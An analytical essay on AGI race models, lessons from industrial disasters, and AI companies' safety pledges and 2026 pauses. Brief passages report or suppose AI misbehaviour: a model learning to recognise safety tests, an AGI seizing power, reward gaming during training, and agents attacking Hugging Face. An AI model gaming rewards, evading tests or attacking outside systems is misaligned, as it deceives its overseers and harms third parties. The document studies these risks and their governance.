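In Armstrong's model, a team can increase its safety only by giving up part of its score. But a company with a larger budget might be able to spend more on safety without falling behind. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, addresses this possibility with a model in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI.

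If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. If each firm instead gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but whether it becomes more or less likely to cause a disaster depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for firms below that size and a negative one above it, where they still race because a disaster would hit them even if they stayed out.

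According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, by letting developers invest in safety as well as capability. The effect changes sign at a critical market size, so above that size extra resources must make disaster more likely.

A simplified model, not taken from the paper, shows why the change can come at the point where the expected payoff reaches zero. Suppose a firm reaches AGI at a rate proportional to its spending on speed. The probability that its AGI causes a disaster is the square of the share of its budget spent on speed, so spending 40% on speed creates a 16% risk. The winner gains 1 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 1 if there is. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm that spent everything on speed would take an average of ten years to reach AGI with a small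 budget and one year with a large budget.

| Number of firms | Risk of disaster with small budgets | Risk with budgets ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 18.0% | 18.3% |

With two firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff, and impatience is one of the firms' reasons for speed. Larger budgets bring AGI sooner, so impatience matters less and the firms put a larger share into safety. With ten firms, the expected payoff is negative, so each firm has some reason to delay AGI. With larger budgets, AGI will come soon anyway, so slowing down delays the loss by less and the firms put a larger share into speed. With five firms, the expected payoff is zero, and the size of the budget doesn't affect the risk.

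The critical number depends on what the firms stand to lose. If each would lose ten times as much in a disaster as the winner would gain, the number would fall from five to just over three. The real industry has three developers close to the front and several others behind them, so it is hard to say whether it is above or below the critical number. A developer's wealth alone is poor evidence that it will be careful, because the effect of wealth depends on how many rivals the developer has and how likely a disaster is.

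UChicago Harris also reports a more hopeful result from the paper. If one company can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A leader would then lose much less by slowing down than it would in a model where no rival slows down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about restraint by a single company. The paper models three labs from the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months, and the probability falls to 4.1%. But if only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less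 of the benefit.

Gan separates two reasons for racing. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, and each wants the commercial prize for being first. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly risks, and a value of 1.39 corresponds to the 75% probability of catastrophe. If labs were influenced only by impatience and the neglect of other labs' losses, they would accept an extra month that reduced the hazard by at least 0.0075. Competition for the prize accounts for the difference between 0.0075 and 0.083.

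These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The calculation therefore assumes that companies race this hard and shows how much a common rule might help if they do. It also suggests that requiring more safety work without limiting speed has only a moderate effect. Raising every lab's share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25% would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%.

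### When a leader would pause

In the models so far, developers choose their level of care or their pace once. Real companies watch each other and can change course, and some have paused parts of their work. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. In their model, safety progress raises the level of capability the world can handle at a steady rate, which is slower than the firms' full speed. Carlsmith's picture of a capability frontier and a safety range has much the same structure.

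While the more advanced firm is above the safe level, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk may grow as the firm gets further above that level. It continues during a pause, because the dangerous system still exists, and disappears only when safety catches up. Before any disaster, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

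Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing this game. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If both firms are exactly at the safe level, they advance together at the speed of safety progress. Which of these is stable depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur once the firms are above the safe level:

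- At low hazard, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the safe threshold cannot sustain pacing permanently.
- At intermediate hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- At high hazard, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the risk of disaster is low, firms race because the extra profit is worth the risk to them. Suppose their profits would grow by 4% a year if both raced and by 2% if both paced their work to match progress in safety. Pacing is then better for them only if the risk of disaster from racing is more than about 2% a year. At 1.5%, two firms that care only about profits would rather race, although they would probably cause a disaster within 50 years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took society's losses into account.

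High hazard rules out racing because it gives a leader reason to pause. A firm that is level with a racing rival gains nothing by pausing, since the rival will push the frontier forward anyway. But a leader controls the frontier until the follower catches up. If the hazard is high enough, the future profits a leader protects by pausing outweigh the growth it gives up. In Armstrong's model a lead helps by protecting the leader from being overtaken, whereas here it also lets the leader lower the risk by pausing.

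In the intermediate range, a firm will do whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is pacing or racing. Evidence about a rival's intentions could therefore change the outcome even if nobody's opinion of the danger had changed. Faster safety progress makes pacing stable in more cases, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

All this assumes that each firm can see what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that deploy new capabilities after a delay, during which the capabilities stay hidden and produce neither profit nor risk. Suppose the delay is six months and safety progress runs at half the firms' full speed. If two firms are level and have agreed to pace, one of them can secretly race for six months before the other finds out. By then its lead equals three months of full-speed work. A longer delay allows a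 bigger secret lead, which makes cheating more tempting and pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information could make teams less careful, but here it makes care easier to sustain, because firms that can see a violation can respond to it.

Trust matters as well as visibility. A companion paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes from advancing the technology, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. When each can immediately see the other stop, development ends at a definite level of technology. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

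This reasoning fails if a firm is slow to detect that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground to a rival that may continue for a long time, and racing forever can become an equilibrium, which makes a disaster certain eventually. The same thing happens if each firm thinks it quite likely that the other would never stop. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. Somewhat faster detection can make things worse at this level of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

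A chief executive could sincerely want to stop and still be right that stopping alone would achieve little. The papers suggest testing that sincerity by whether the executive welcomes measures that make stopping visible to rivals. Such measures would remove the obstacle, so an executive who really faces it should welcome them, while one who uses it as an excuse has less reason to.

### An experiment with human players

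*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how 172 pairs of participants behaved in a simple race based on earlier models of this kind. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player forward 1 step, while an Unsafe move took them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

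The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average race would last nine. Over nine rounds, a player who always chose Unsafe would advance 13.5 steps, against 9 for one who always chose Safe. But Unsafe moves carried a risk of a setback, which applied if the player won or tied. The risk was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 90% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe a third of the time faced a 30% risk.

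The experiment supported neither of the two hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, which they measured separately, to predict Unsafe moves, but found no evidence that they did. Players chose Unsafe often in every group, even when the maximum risk was 90%.

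The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players responded to each other. After a rival's Unsafe move, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, depending on which other factors the analysis included. The evidence for this was strong in both full analyses (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002). People who started with an Unsafe move also tended to make more of them later, although the evidence for this was weaker once the analysis accounted for how the race had developed.

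The title's claim about falling behind has less support. Players who were ahead made fewer Unsafe moves only when both players had just played Safe. Even then, the effect was barely significant with each player's first move included in the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. In the analysis that included first moves, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter after a Safe move, but raised them by nearly a fifth after an Unsafe one.

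Players in this game got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders were often people who tended to choose it. That makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from this tendency. Controlling for a player's first move accounts for some of the tendency, which may be why it changes the result. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

The experiment therefore gives much more support to the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals than to the idea that a lead produces care. But the first idea came from an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment should test it before anyone relies on it. The researchers also built a model in which players copy successful strategies, and it reproduced the broad differences between the groups. In the best-fitting version, success only weakly influenced which strategies spread, so much of what the players did looks like noise under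 the model.

The game also differs from an AGI race in important ways. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AGI disaster would hurt the rival too. The players were individuals making quick decisions, with no boards, investors or safety staff. If companies let AI systems make these decisions, the outcome could be different again. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models adopted extreme policies when they played the same kind of race, while human players varied more.

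### Safety at a known price

In all of these models, a developer that chooses to be safe succeeds. Armstrong's teams pick a value of s and get exactly that probability of success. In the models of competing firms, spending on safety reliably lowers the risk, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see exactly where the safe level is and stop there. In the experiment, players had a button marked Safe that always worked. No one misjudges how dangerous the technology is, accidentally ruins the evidence of danger, or pays for a safety method that fails.

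Small changes to Armstrong's model show how much this matters. If e = 0.5 and one team leads the other by 0.3, the leader can have a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. But if both teams believe that missing precautions are only half as dangerous as they really are, the follower thinks it would have a 50% chance of success with no precautions, and prefers this to letting the leader win. The leader can then stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.3, where the follower cannot beat it even by dropping every precaution. This raises the real risk of disaster to 70%.

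Mistakes in carrying out the work have a different effect. Suppose a team achieves only a fraction of the safety level s it plans for. If it plans for 0.6 and the fraction is 0.75, it gets 0.45. The leader again chooses the highest level that will not provoke the follower, and each team knows how competent the other is.

| Fraction of its plan the leader achieves | Fraction the follower would achieve | Safety the leader can plan for | Probability that the first AGI is safe |
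|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 45% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 27% |

If both teams are equally prone to error, the leader plans for as much safety as before but achieves less of it. The probability of success then cannot exceed 75%, however long the lead. If the leader is the more competent team, the follower would rather let it win than take over with a worse system, so the leader can take full precautions. If the leader is less competent, it carries out its plan badly, and its rival has a better reason to undercut it.

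The follower may also be wrong about this. Suppose both teams would achieve 75% of their plans, but the follower believes it would achieve 90% and the leader only 60%. A leader that knows what the follower believes can plan for a safety level of only 0.45, and the probability that the first AGI is safe falls from 45% to 34%.

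## What other dangerous industries show about competent organisations

In the race models, competence is the fraction of a plan that a team carries out, and that fraction is assumed to be known. Nobody has measured it for AI companies, but researchers have long studied what raises or lowers it in nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight and naval operations. Some skilled, well-funded organisations in these fields have gone decades without a disaster, while others have had disasters that their own engineers had warned them about.

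### Two theories of accidents

High-reliability theory grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which did dangerous work with remarkably few serious errors. Its supporters think other organisations can learn to do the same. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of their assumption that well-designed and well-managed organisations can be "significantly more rational and effective than can individuals".

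On this theory, reliable organisations have several unusual habits. Staff treat small failures as signs of deeper problems, so if a valve sticks once, they find out why even though it did no harm. People defer to whoever knows most about a problem, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, a junior sailor who sees a loose tool on the deck can stop the landings. The organisation also keeps spare people, equipment and time so it can deal with surprises without neglecting other work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, adds that such organisations spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision.

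The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. According to his normal accident theory, which PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) summarises, a major accident is almost inevitable in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, whatever its operators do to make it safer. A system is complex in Perrow's sense if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody foresees, and tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little chance to intervene. A nuclear reactor is both, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can be held the following week.

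Perrow developed the theory from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how a relief valve stuck open and the instruments gave confusing, partly contradictory readings. The operators had trained for the faults they expected, but this combination was new to them, and they made important decisions with a false picture of the reactor. Perrow thought extra safeguards could make such accidents more likely, because they add parts that can interact.

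An AI company can partly choose how tightly coupled its work is. It can pause a training run for a week, but it can't easily pause thousands of AI agents already working on customers' computers.

Both schools accept that complex, tightly coupled systems can fail through unforeseen interactions, but they disagree about whether good organisation can keep preventing such failures. A clean safety record doesn't settle the disagreement. A plant with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 61% chance of running for 50 years without one, so Perrow's supporters can argue that almost any organisation that seems safe just hasn't had its accident yet.

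A better test would compare organisations that run the same technology in different ways. Perrow would be wrong about that technology if organisations with high-reliability habits had far fewer disasters, and right if the disaster rate hardly depended on management at all. The original research could not make this comparison because, as Bourrier (2011) explains, the researchers decided at the start which organisations counted as highly reliable. They could find out what these organisations had in common, but not whether accident-prone ones lacked it. Bourrier also thinks that each theory fits only a few cases, and Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The habits are therefore plausible signs of competence, but nobody has shown how much they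 improve safety.

### How NASA came to accept a known fault

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

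Engineers and managers had convinced themselves over several years that the damage was safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records and rejected the obvious explanation that managers under pressure to launch knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She found in her 1996 book that nobody had broken the rules or taken a risk they understood to be serious, according to the summary in Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that no one was "playing 'Russian roulette'".

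Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. Each time, NASA and its contractor went through the same cycle:

1. Engineers noticed a sign of possible danger.
2. They officially recorded it as a possible danger.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back.

The reviews in step 3 were serious. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty as a further seal, and their repeated fixes seemed to work. But each review compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted, instead of with the original standard. Suppose a panel accepts damage up to 10% worse than the last damage it accepted. After 24 reviews, it could accept damage nearly ten times as bad as the original limit (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8) without ever approving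 a big change. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. *Challenger*'s last mission was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 29%. None of those 24 had launched in such cold. The engineers wanted a minimum launch temperature of 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how this firm limit softened into the view that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

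The engineers lost the argument because they didn't have enough data to prove the launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues trace this to pressure from a schedule that had already slipped several times. Engineers had once needed to show a flight was safe, but by then anyone who wanted to stop one had to show it was dangerous. A safety case would restore the original burden of proof.

Vaughan's account suggests that sincerity is weak protection. NASA's managers would presumably have stopped the launch if they had believed the danger was real, but by following the organisation's procedures they had gradually come to believe it wasn't. Caution depends on recognising danger, and a failure of competence had kept them from recognising it. The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 supports her explanation over the gambling one. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many earlier flights, and NASA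 had come to accept that too, 17 years after *Challenger* and under different managers. In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle that NASA treated as an operational one. Every mission produced anomalies in many parts, so one more didn't look like a warning.

AI companies also see odd behaviour in every new model. A company that checks only whether a model deceives users more often than the last one could repeat NASA's mistake, even if it runs every test honestly.

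### The submarine safety programme

The US Navy's nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test on 10 April 1963, with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought that a seawater pipe had probably burst in the engine room. The submarine might have survived that alone, but tests on other submarines, described in the Navy's history of the accident, showed that ice could form in the pipes that blew air into the ballast tanks, so *Thresher* may have been unable to surface. It also had no system for quickly shutting off all the seawater pipes remotely, and the crew would have had to unbolt deck tiles to reach some of the emergency equipment.

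Less than two months later, the Navy founded its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the programme set a certification standard specifying the minimum work needed for satisfactory confidence in a submarine's critical systems and in its ability to control its depth. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, lists work discipline, control of materials and documentation among the programme's pillars. A shipyard must be able to show what a critical pipe is made of and how workers fitted it.

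| Period | Submarines lost outside combat |
|---|---|
| 1943 to 1963 (21 years) | 5 |
| First 50 years of SUBSAFE | 1, without SUBSAFE certification |

The exception was USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, confirms that the Navy lost no certified submarine in those 50 years. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 12 submarines in that time. There would be about a 1% chance of a split this uneven between the two periods if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

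SUBSAFE doesn't explain all of the improvement in safety, because nuclear submarines replaced older diesel boats over the same period and the Navy also improved its designs. Still, the record counts against the most pessimistic reading of Perrow. *Thresher* was a complex machine, and it probably sank through the kind of interaction he had in mind, in which a leak became fatal because ice blocked the air supply to its ballast tanks. The Navy responded by working more carefully and by making changes so that one fault was less likely to lead to another. Organisations can use Perrow's theory in this way to decide what to redesign.

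The programme also deliberately concentrates on keeping water out and getting the boat back to the surface, rather than trying to prevent every accident. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress after the loss of *Columbia* that his office was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. In a lecture that NAVSEA reported, Sullivan described a cycle in which a tragedy leads to better safety, which leads to complacency and then another tragedy.

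### What high-reliability engineering could offer AGI

If an AI company wanted to copy such methods, it would first have to work out which of them make sense for AGI. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, lists what such teams do:

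- They specify exactly what the device must do, and in what conditions.
- They understand it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts, including how often the parts fail.
- They run many kinds of test and compare the measurements with their predictions.
- They don't count on the device until it has passed a realistic full-scale trial, if one is possible.
- They inspect every component and assembly, and check the design against the specification and the specification against the real need.
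- They investigate faults and near misses, and have people try to break the system.

The tests show whether the team understands the device, as well as whether the device survives. Suppose a team predicts that a bracket will vibrate 40 times a second, and it vibrates 46 times without breaking. The bracket has passed, but the team has misunderstood something, perhaps something more important than the bracket. Similarly, if an AI company expects a new training method to halve a model's rate of lying and the rate falls by 98%, it should find out why, because the model may have learned to recognise the test.

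Byrnes thinks that the first item on his list fails for AGI, at least in its usual form. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the business didn't exist. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things that its developers couldn't have written down.

Byrnes also thinks that AGI needs these practices more than most technologies do. His former colleagues could test their sensor against heat and radiation, but they couldn't test it in the Sun's atmosphere before it had to work there. It worked perfectly because they understood it. The first AGI that has a real opportunity to seize power will also have to behave well without having been tested in that situation. The specification would therefore have to describe the AGI's motives or disposition instead of its actions,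 and Byrnes admits that he doesn't know how anyone would write or test one.

Byrnes is partly answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for hundreds of pages of specified behaviours and error tolerances. He argues that an AGI that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, while one that obeys the spirit would need only one line telling it not to do bad things. The claim about one line is slightly overstated, since people disagree about what is bad and developers could use a long document to tell an obedient system what they mean. One commenter points out that much of the safety work on current chatbots consists of writing such documents. But Byrnes is right that a document doesn't make a system obedient.

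Another objection is that companies can test weaker systems and proceed gradually. Byrnes compares this to testing whether a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere by exploding one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful. Small tests are reassuring only if someone understands how the danger grows. He makes the same point about a suggestion to get 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks, since a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain.

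Other engineers who replied to him were more hopeful. One suggested that if only 0.1% of AI instances were misaligned, developers could build a reliable system out of unreliable parts, as engineers often do. If three instances check each other and fail independently, all three will fail together only once in a billion cases. But copies of one model share the same training, so a single fault could affect them all. If the chance of such a fault is even one in 10,000, the risk is at least 100,000 times higher than that calculation suggests.

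Troynikov proposes applying reliability engineering to things engineers can measure, such as the computing power and electricity a model uses. This has some of the appeal of security mindset, because a hard limit on these works without any theory of the model's motives. But tight limits would make the AGI less useful and so add to the alignment tax.

An AI company could adopt the last two items on Byrnes's list now, because inspecting training code and investigating near misses don't require a theory of motivation. Byrnes doubts that any existing or likely future AI company has the ability, culture, time or even the wish to do everything on the list for AGI.

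### How far the comparison holds

The US Navy created its SUBSAFE safety programme after losing the submarine *Thresher*, and American nuclear operators founded a body to inspect each other's plants after Three Mile Island. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj suggests that AI companies could learn a lot from the nuclear industry. But the Navy and the nuclear industry both learned from accidents that the rest of the world survived. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might leave nobody able to recover or to work out what went wrong. AI companies will therefore have to learn from smaller failures. They have an advantage over the Navy here, because they can save a copy of a model and put it back into the same situation many times.

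Improvement can also be slow. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported a fall in serious safety events over about eight years of changes to its management and culture. Even if the report is accurate, an AI company with a lead of a few months couldn't finish a programme like that if it started only when it noticed that AGI was close.

The older industries mostly had more stable designs too. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) observes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of the process they protect, while AI companies have benchmarks. An engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but often can't tell whether a model's strange answer signals danger. The Parker probe worked the first time despite its new design, but its builders understood the physics.

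Regulation is another difference, but its protection has limits. After Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing modified its old 737 because that was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The result, the 737 MAX, had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Barkett and colleagues report that Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work for the regulator, and that the regulator's managers overruled objections from its engineers. Competition had weakened safety even in a mature industry with a regulator and 50 years' experience of the 737. AI companies have much less experience than Boeing, and they mostly write and enforce their own safety frameworks.

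Barkett and colleagues accept that AI companies know far more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and employ many people to study them. But Thiokol's engineers also knew about the problem with the O-rings, and that did not prevent the Challenger disaster.

### Studies of safety culture at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues examine AI companies for four causes of past disasters in other industries: pressure to produce, false confidence after earlier successes, barriers that keep bad news from decision-makers, and declining outside oversight. They find signs of all four, including the departures of safety researchers who complained that products came first. But they chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and the cases can't show how often organisations with these problems go on to have disasters. They acknowledge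 that their evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

One proposed way to tell whether a company is learning or normalising deviance is to date every change to its safety framework and see what came just before it. If the company is learning, changes should follow new evidence about safety, whereas if it is normalising deviance, the rules should loosen after a competitor's release.

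*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published frameworks of 12 companies, partly on their attention to culture. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on risk culture. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Anthropic for compulsory security training and xAI for saying it might survey employees about future developments. Anthropic and Amazon scored 50% on leaders' commitment to managing risk, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. Anthropic and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, made arguably the strongest commitments to letting staff speak up.

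These scores rate companies' documents. A company could have an excellent culture and never describe it, and promising that it may survey its staff takes almost no effort. It is hard to believe that xAI has one of the industry's best risk cultures, since Rinehart singled it out as the exception to the industry's progress on alignment. The low scores show that most companies have made few public commitments that outsiders could hold them to.

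*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors assess a company's internal safety culture on a scale borrowed from safety engineering. The scale runs from "pathological" organisations, which deny problems and blame people, through reactive, bureaucratic and proactive ones, to "generative" organisations, which look for hidden faults before these cause an accident. To place a company on the scale, auditors would check whether it actively looks for such faults as well as whether it has the right policies.

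Until auditors do this, much of the inside evidence will come from people who have left. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In October 2026, after resigning, he wrote that the company was not taking enough care. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he complained that OpenAI fixes problems only when they emerge, with far less redundancy than nuclear power or aviation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson could see closely how the launches worked, but he is one witness, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff.

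*Unsafe at any AUC* warns companies not to treat safety culture as a component that they can install. Culture affects which precautions staff see as possible and legitimate, but somebody still has to take them. The most useful signs of competence are therefore things that a company does:

- It judges each new model against limits that it fixed in advance, as well as against the previous model.
- It requires evidence of safety before going ahead, and stops when the evidence is ambiguous.
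- It investigates small failures and near misses until it finds the cause, and tells outsiders what it found.
- It writes down what it expects a safety test to show, and investigates surprisingly good results as well as bad ones.
- Someone who doesn't answer to the people responsible for the launch date can stop a training run or a release, and has done so.
- Staff who object to a decision get a written answer, and can take the objection to someone outside their own chain of command.
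- It has enough spare staff and computing power to deal with an unexpected fault without dropping other safety work.

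## What leading companies promised and what they did when care was costly

The best evidence that a company is willing to be careful comes from occasions when care meant losing time, money or part of its lead. Statements about safety are easy to make, and a company would probably adopt a safety measure that pleases customers anyway. There were several such occasions in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed valuable work and gave safety as the reason. Before then, outsiders had to rely mostly on promises.

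### Promises of computing power and promises to pause

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over four years. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the pledge as an early example of such a commitment. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

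Even if OpenAI had fully kept its pledge, it might have devoted little of its computing power to safety. It had promised 20% of the computing power it owned in 2023, not of what it would buy later. If its total doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four.

Gan's results suggest that a company can sensibly promise safety research a fixed share of its computing power before it knows how useful that research will be. Gan uses the same kind of scenario as the model of racing labs, in which full speed leads to catastrophe with a probability of 75%. A lab loses little by committing early to a constant share, unless safety work also speeds up capability research. Safety work also does more good early, because what researchers learn reduces all the later risks. If customers give up about two months' worth of services, at the period's average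 level, and the lab spends the computing power on safety mostly at the start, the probability of catastrophe falls to 51%. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions. A stronger objection than uncertainty is that outsiders can't easily tell safety research from capability research, so a company could keep its pledge partly by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

Promises to pause are somewhat easier to check. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. The company still paused later that year, without having promised to. But a promise to pause matters most when a company's leaders would rather not, and it gives little protection then if they can delete it.

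Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor why Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. The second point is more serious, because even NASA's managers failed to see the danger to *Challenger*.

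Anthropic has also made a conditional promise. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, the company's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. The post says Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival will always refuse. Conditional promises aren't necessarily empty, since in Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms that would never stop alone can stop together if each sees the other do it. But until rivals agree, the promise requires nothing of Anthropic, so it is little evidence that the company is willing to slow down.

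OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level of a dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI has since had to act on this promise. For cyberattacks, the Critical level includes a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as the framework required. The evidence was preliminary, but OpenAI paused this work without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the threshold, as a careful developer would. However, OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the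 tests and judged the safeguards itself. Its framework also lets its leaders reject the advice of its internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe most of what the two companies had stopped by the end of August. The table also includes OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay in November. Pretraining, in the last row, is the long first stage of training, in which a model gains its basic abilities from a very large dataset.

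| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Signs that a model was gaming its rewards | Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview | The same run, from an earlier saved copy | Three days of training lost |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty RL environments and accidental training on chains of thought | Changes to the RL environments in use | Testing and repair of those environments | About a month, while Anthropic rebuilt the system |
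| Anthropic, from April | Exposure to attack growing faster than its defences | Most new product features, as about 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Some new features | Until teams met set criteria, mostly by early summer |
| OpenAI, July | Its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | A more limited and secure way to run code, restored fairly quickly | OpenAI cleared each type of work separately |
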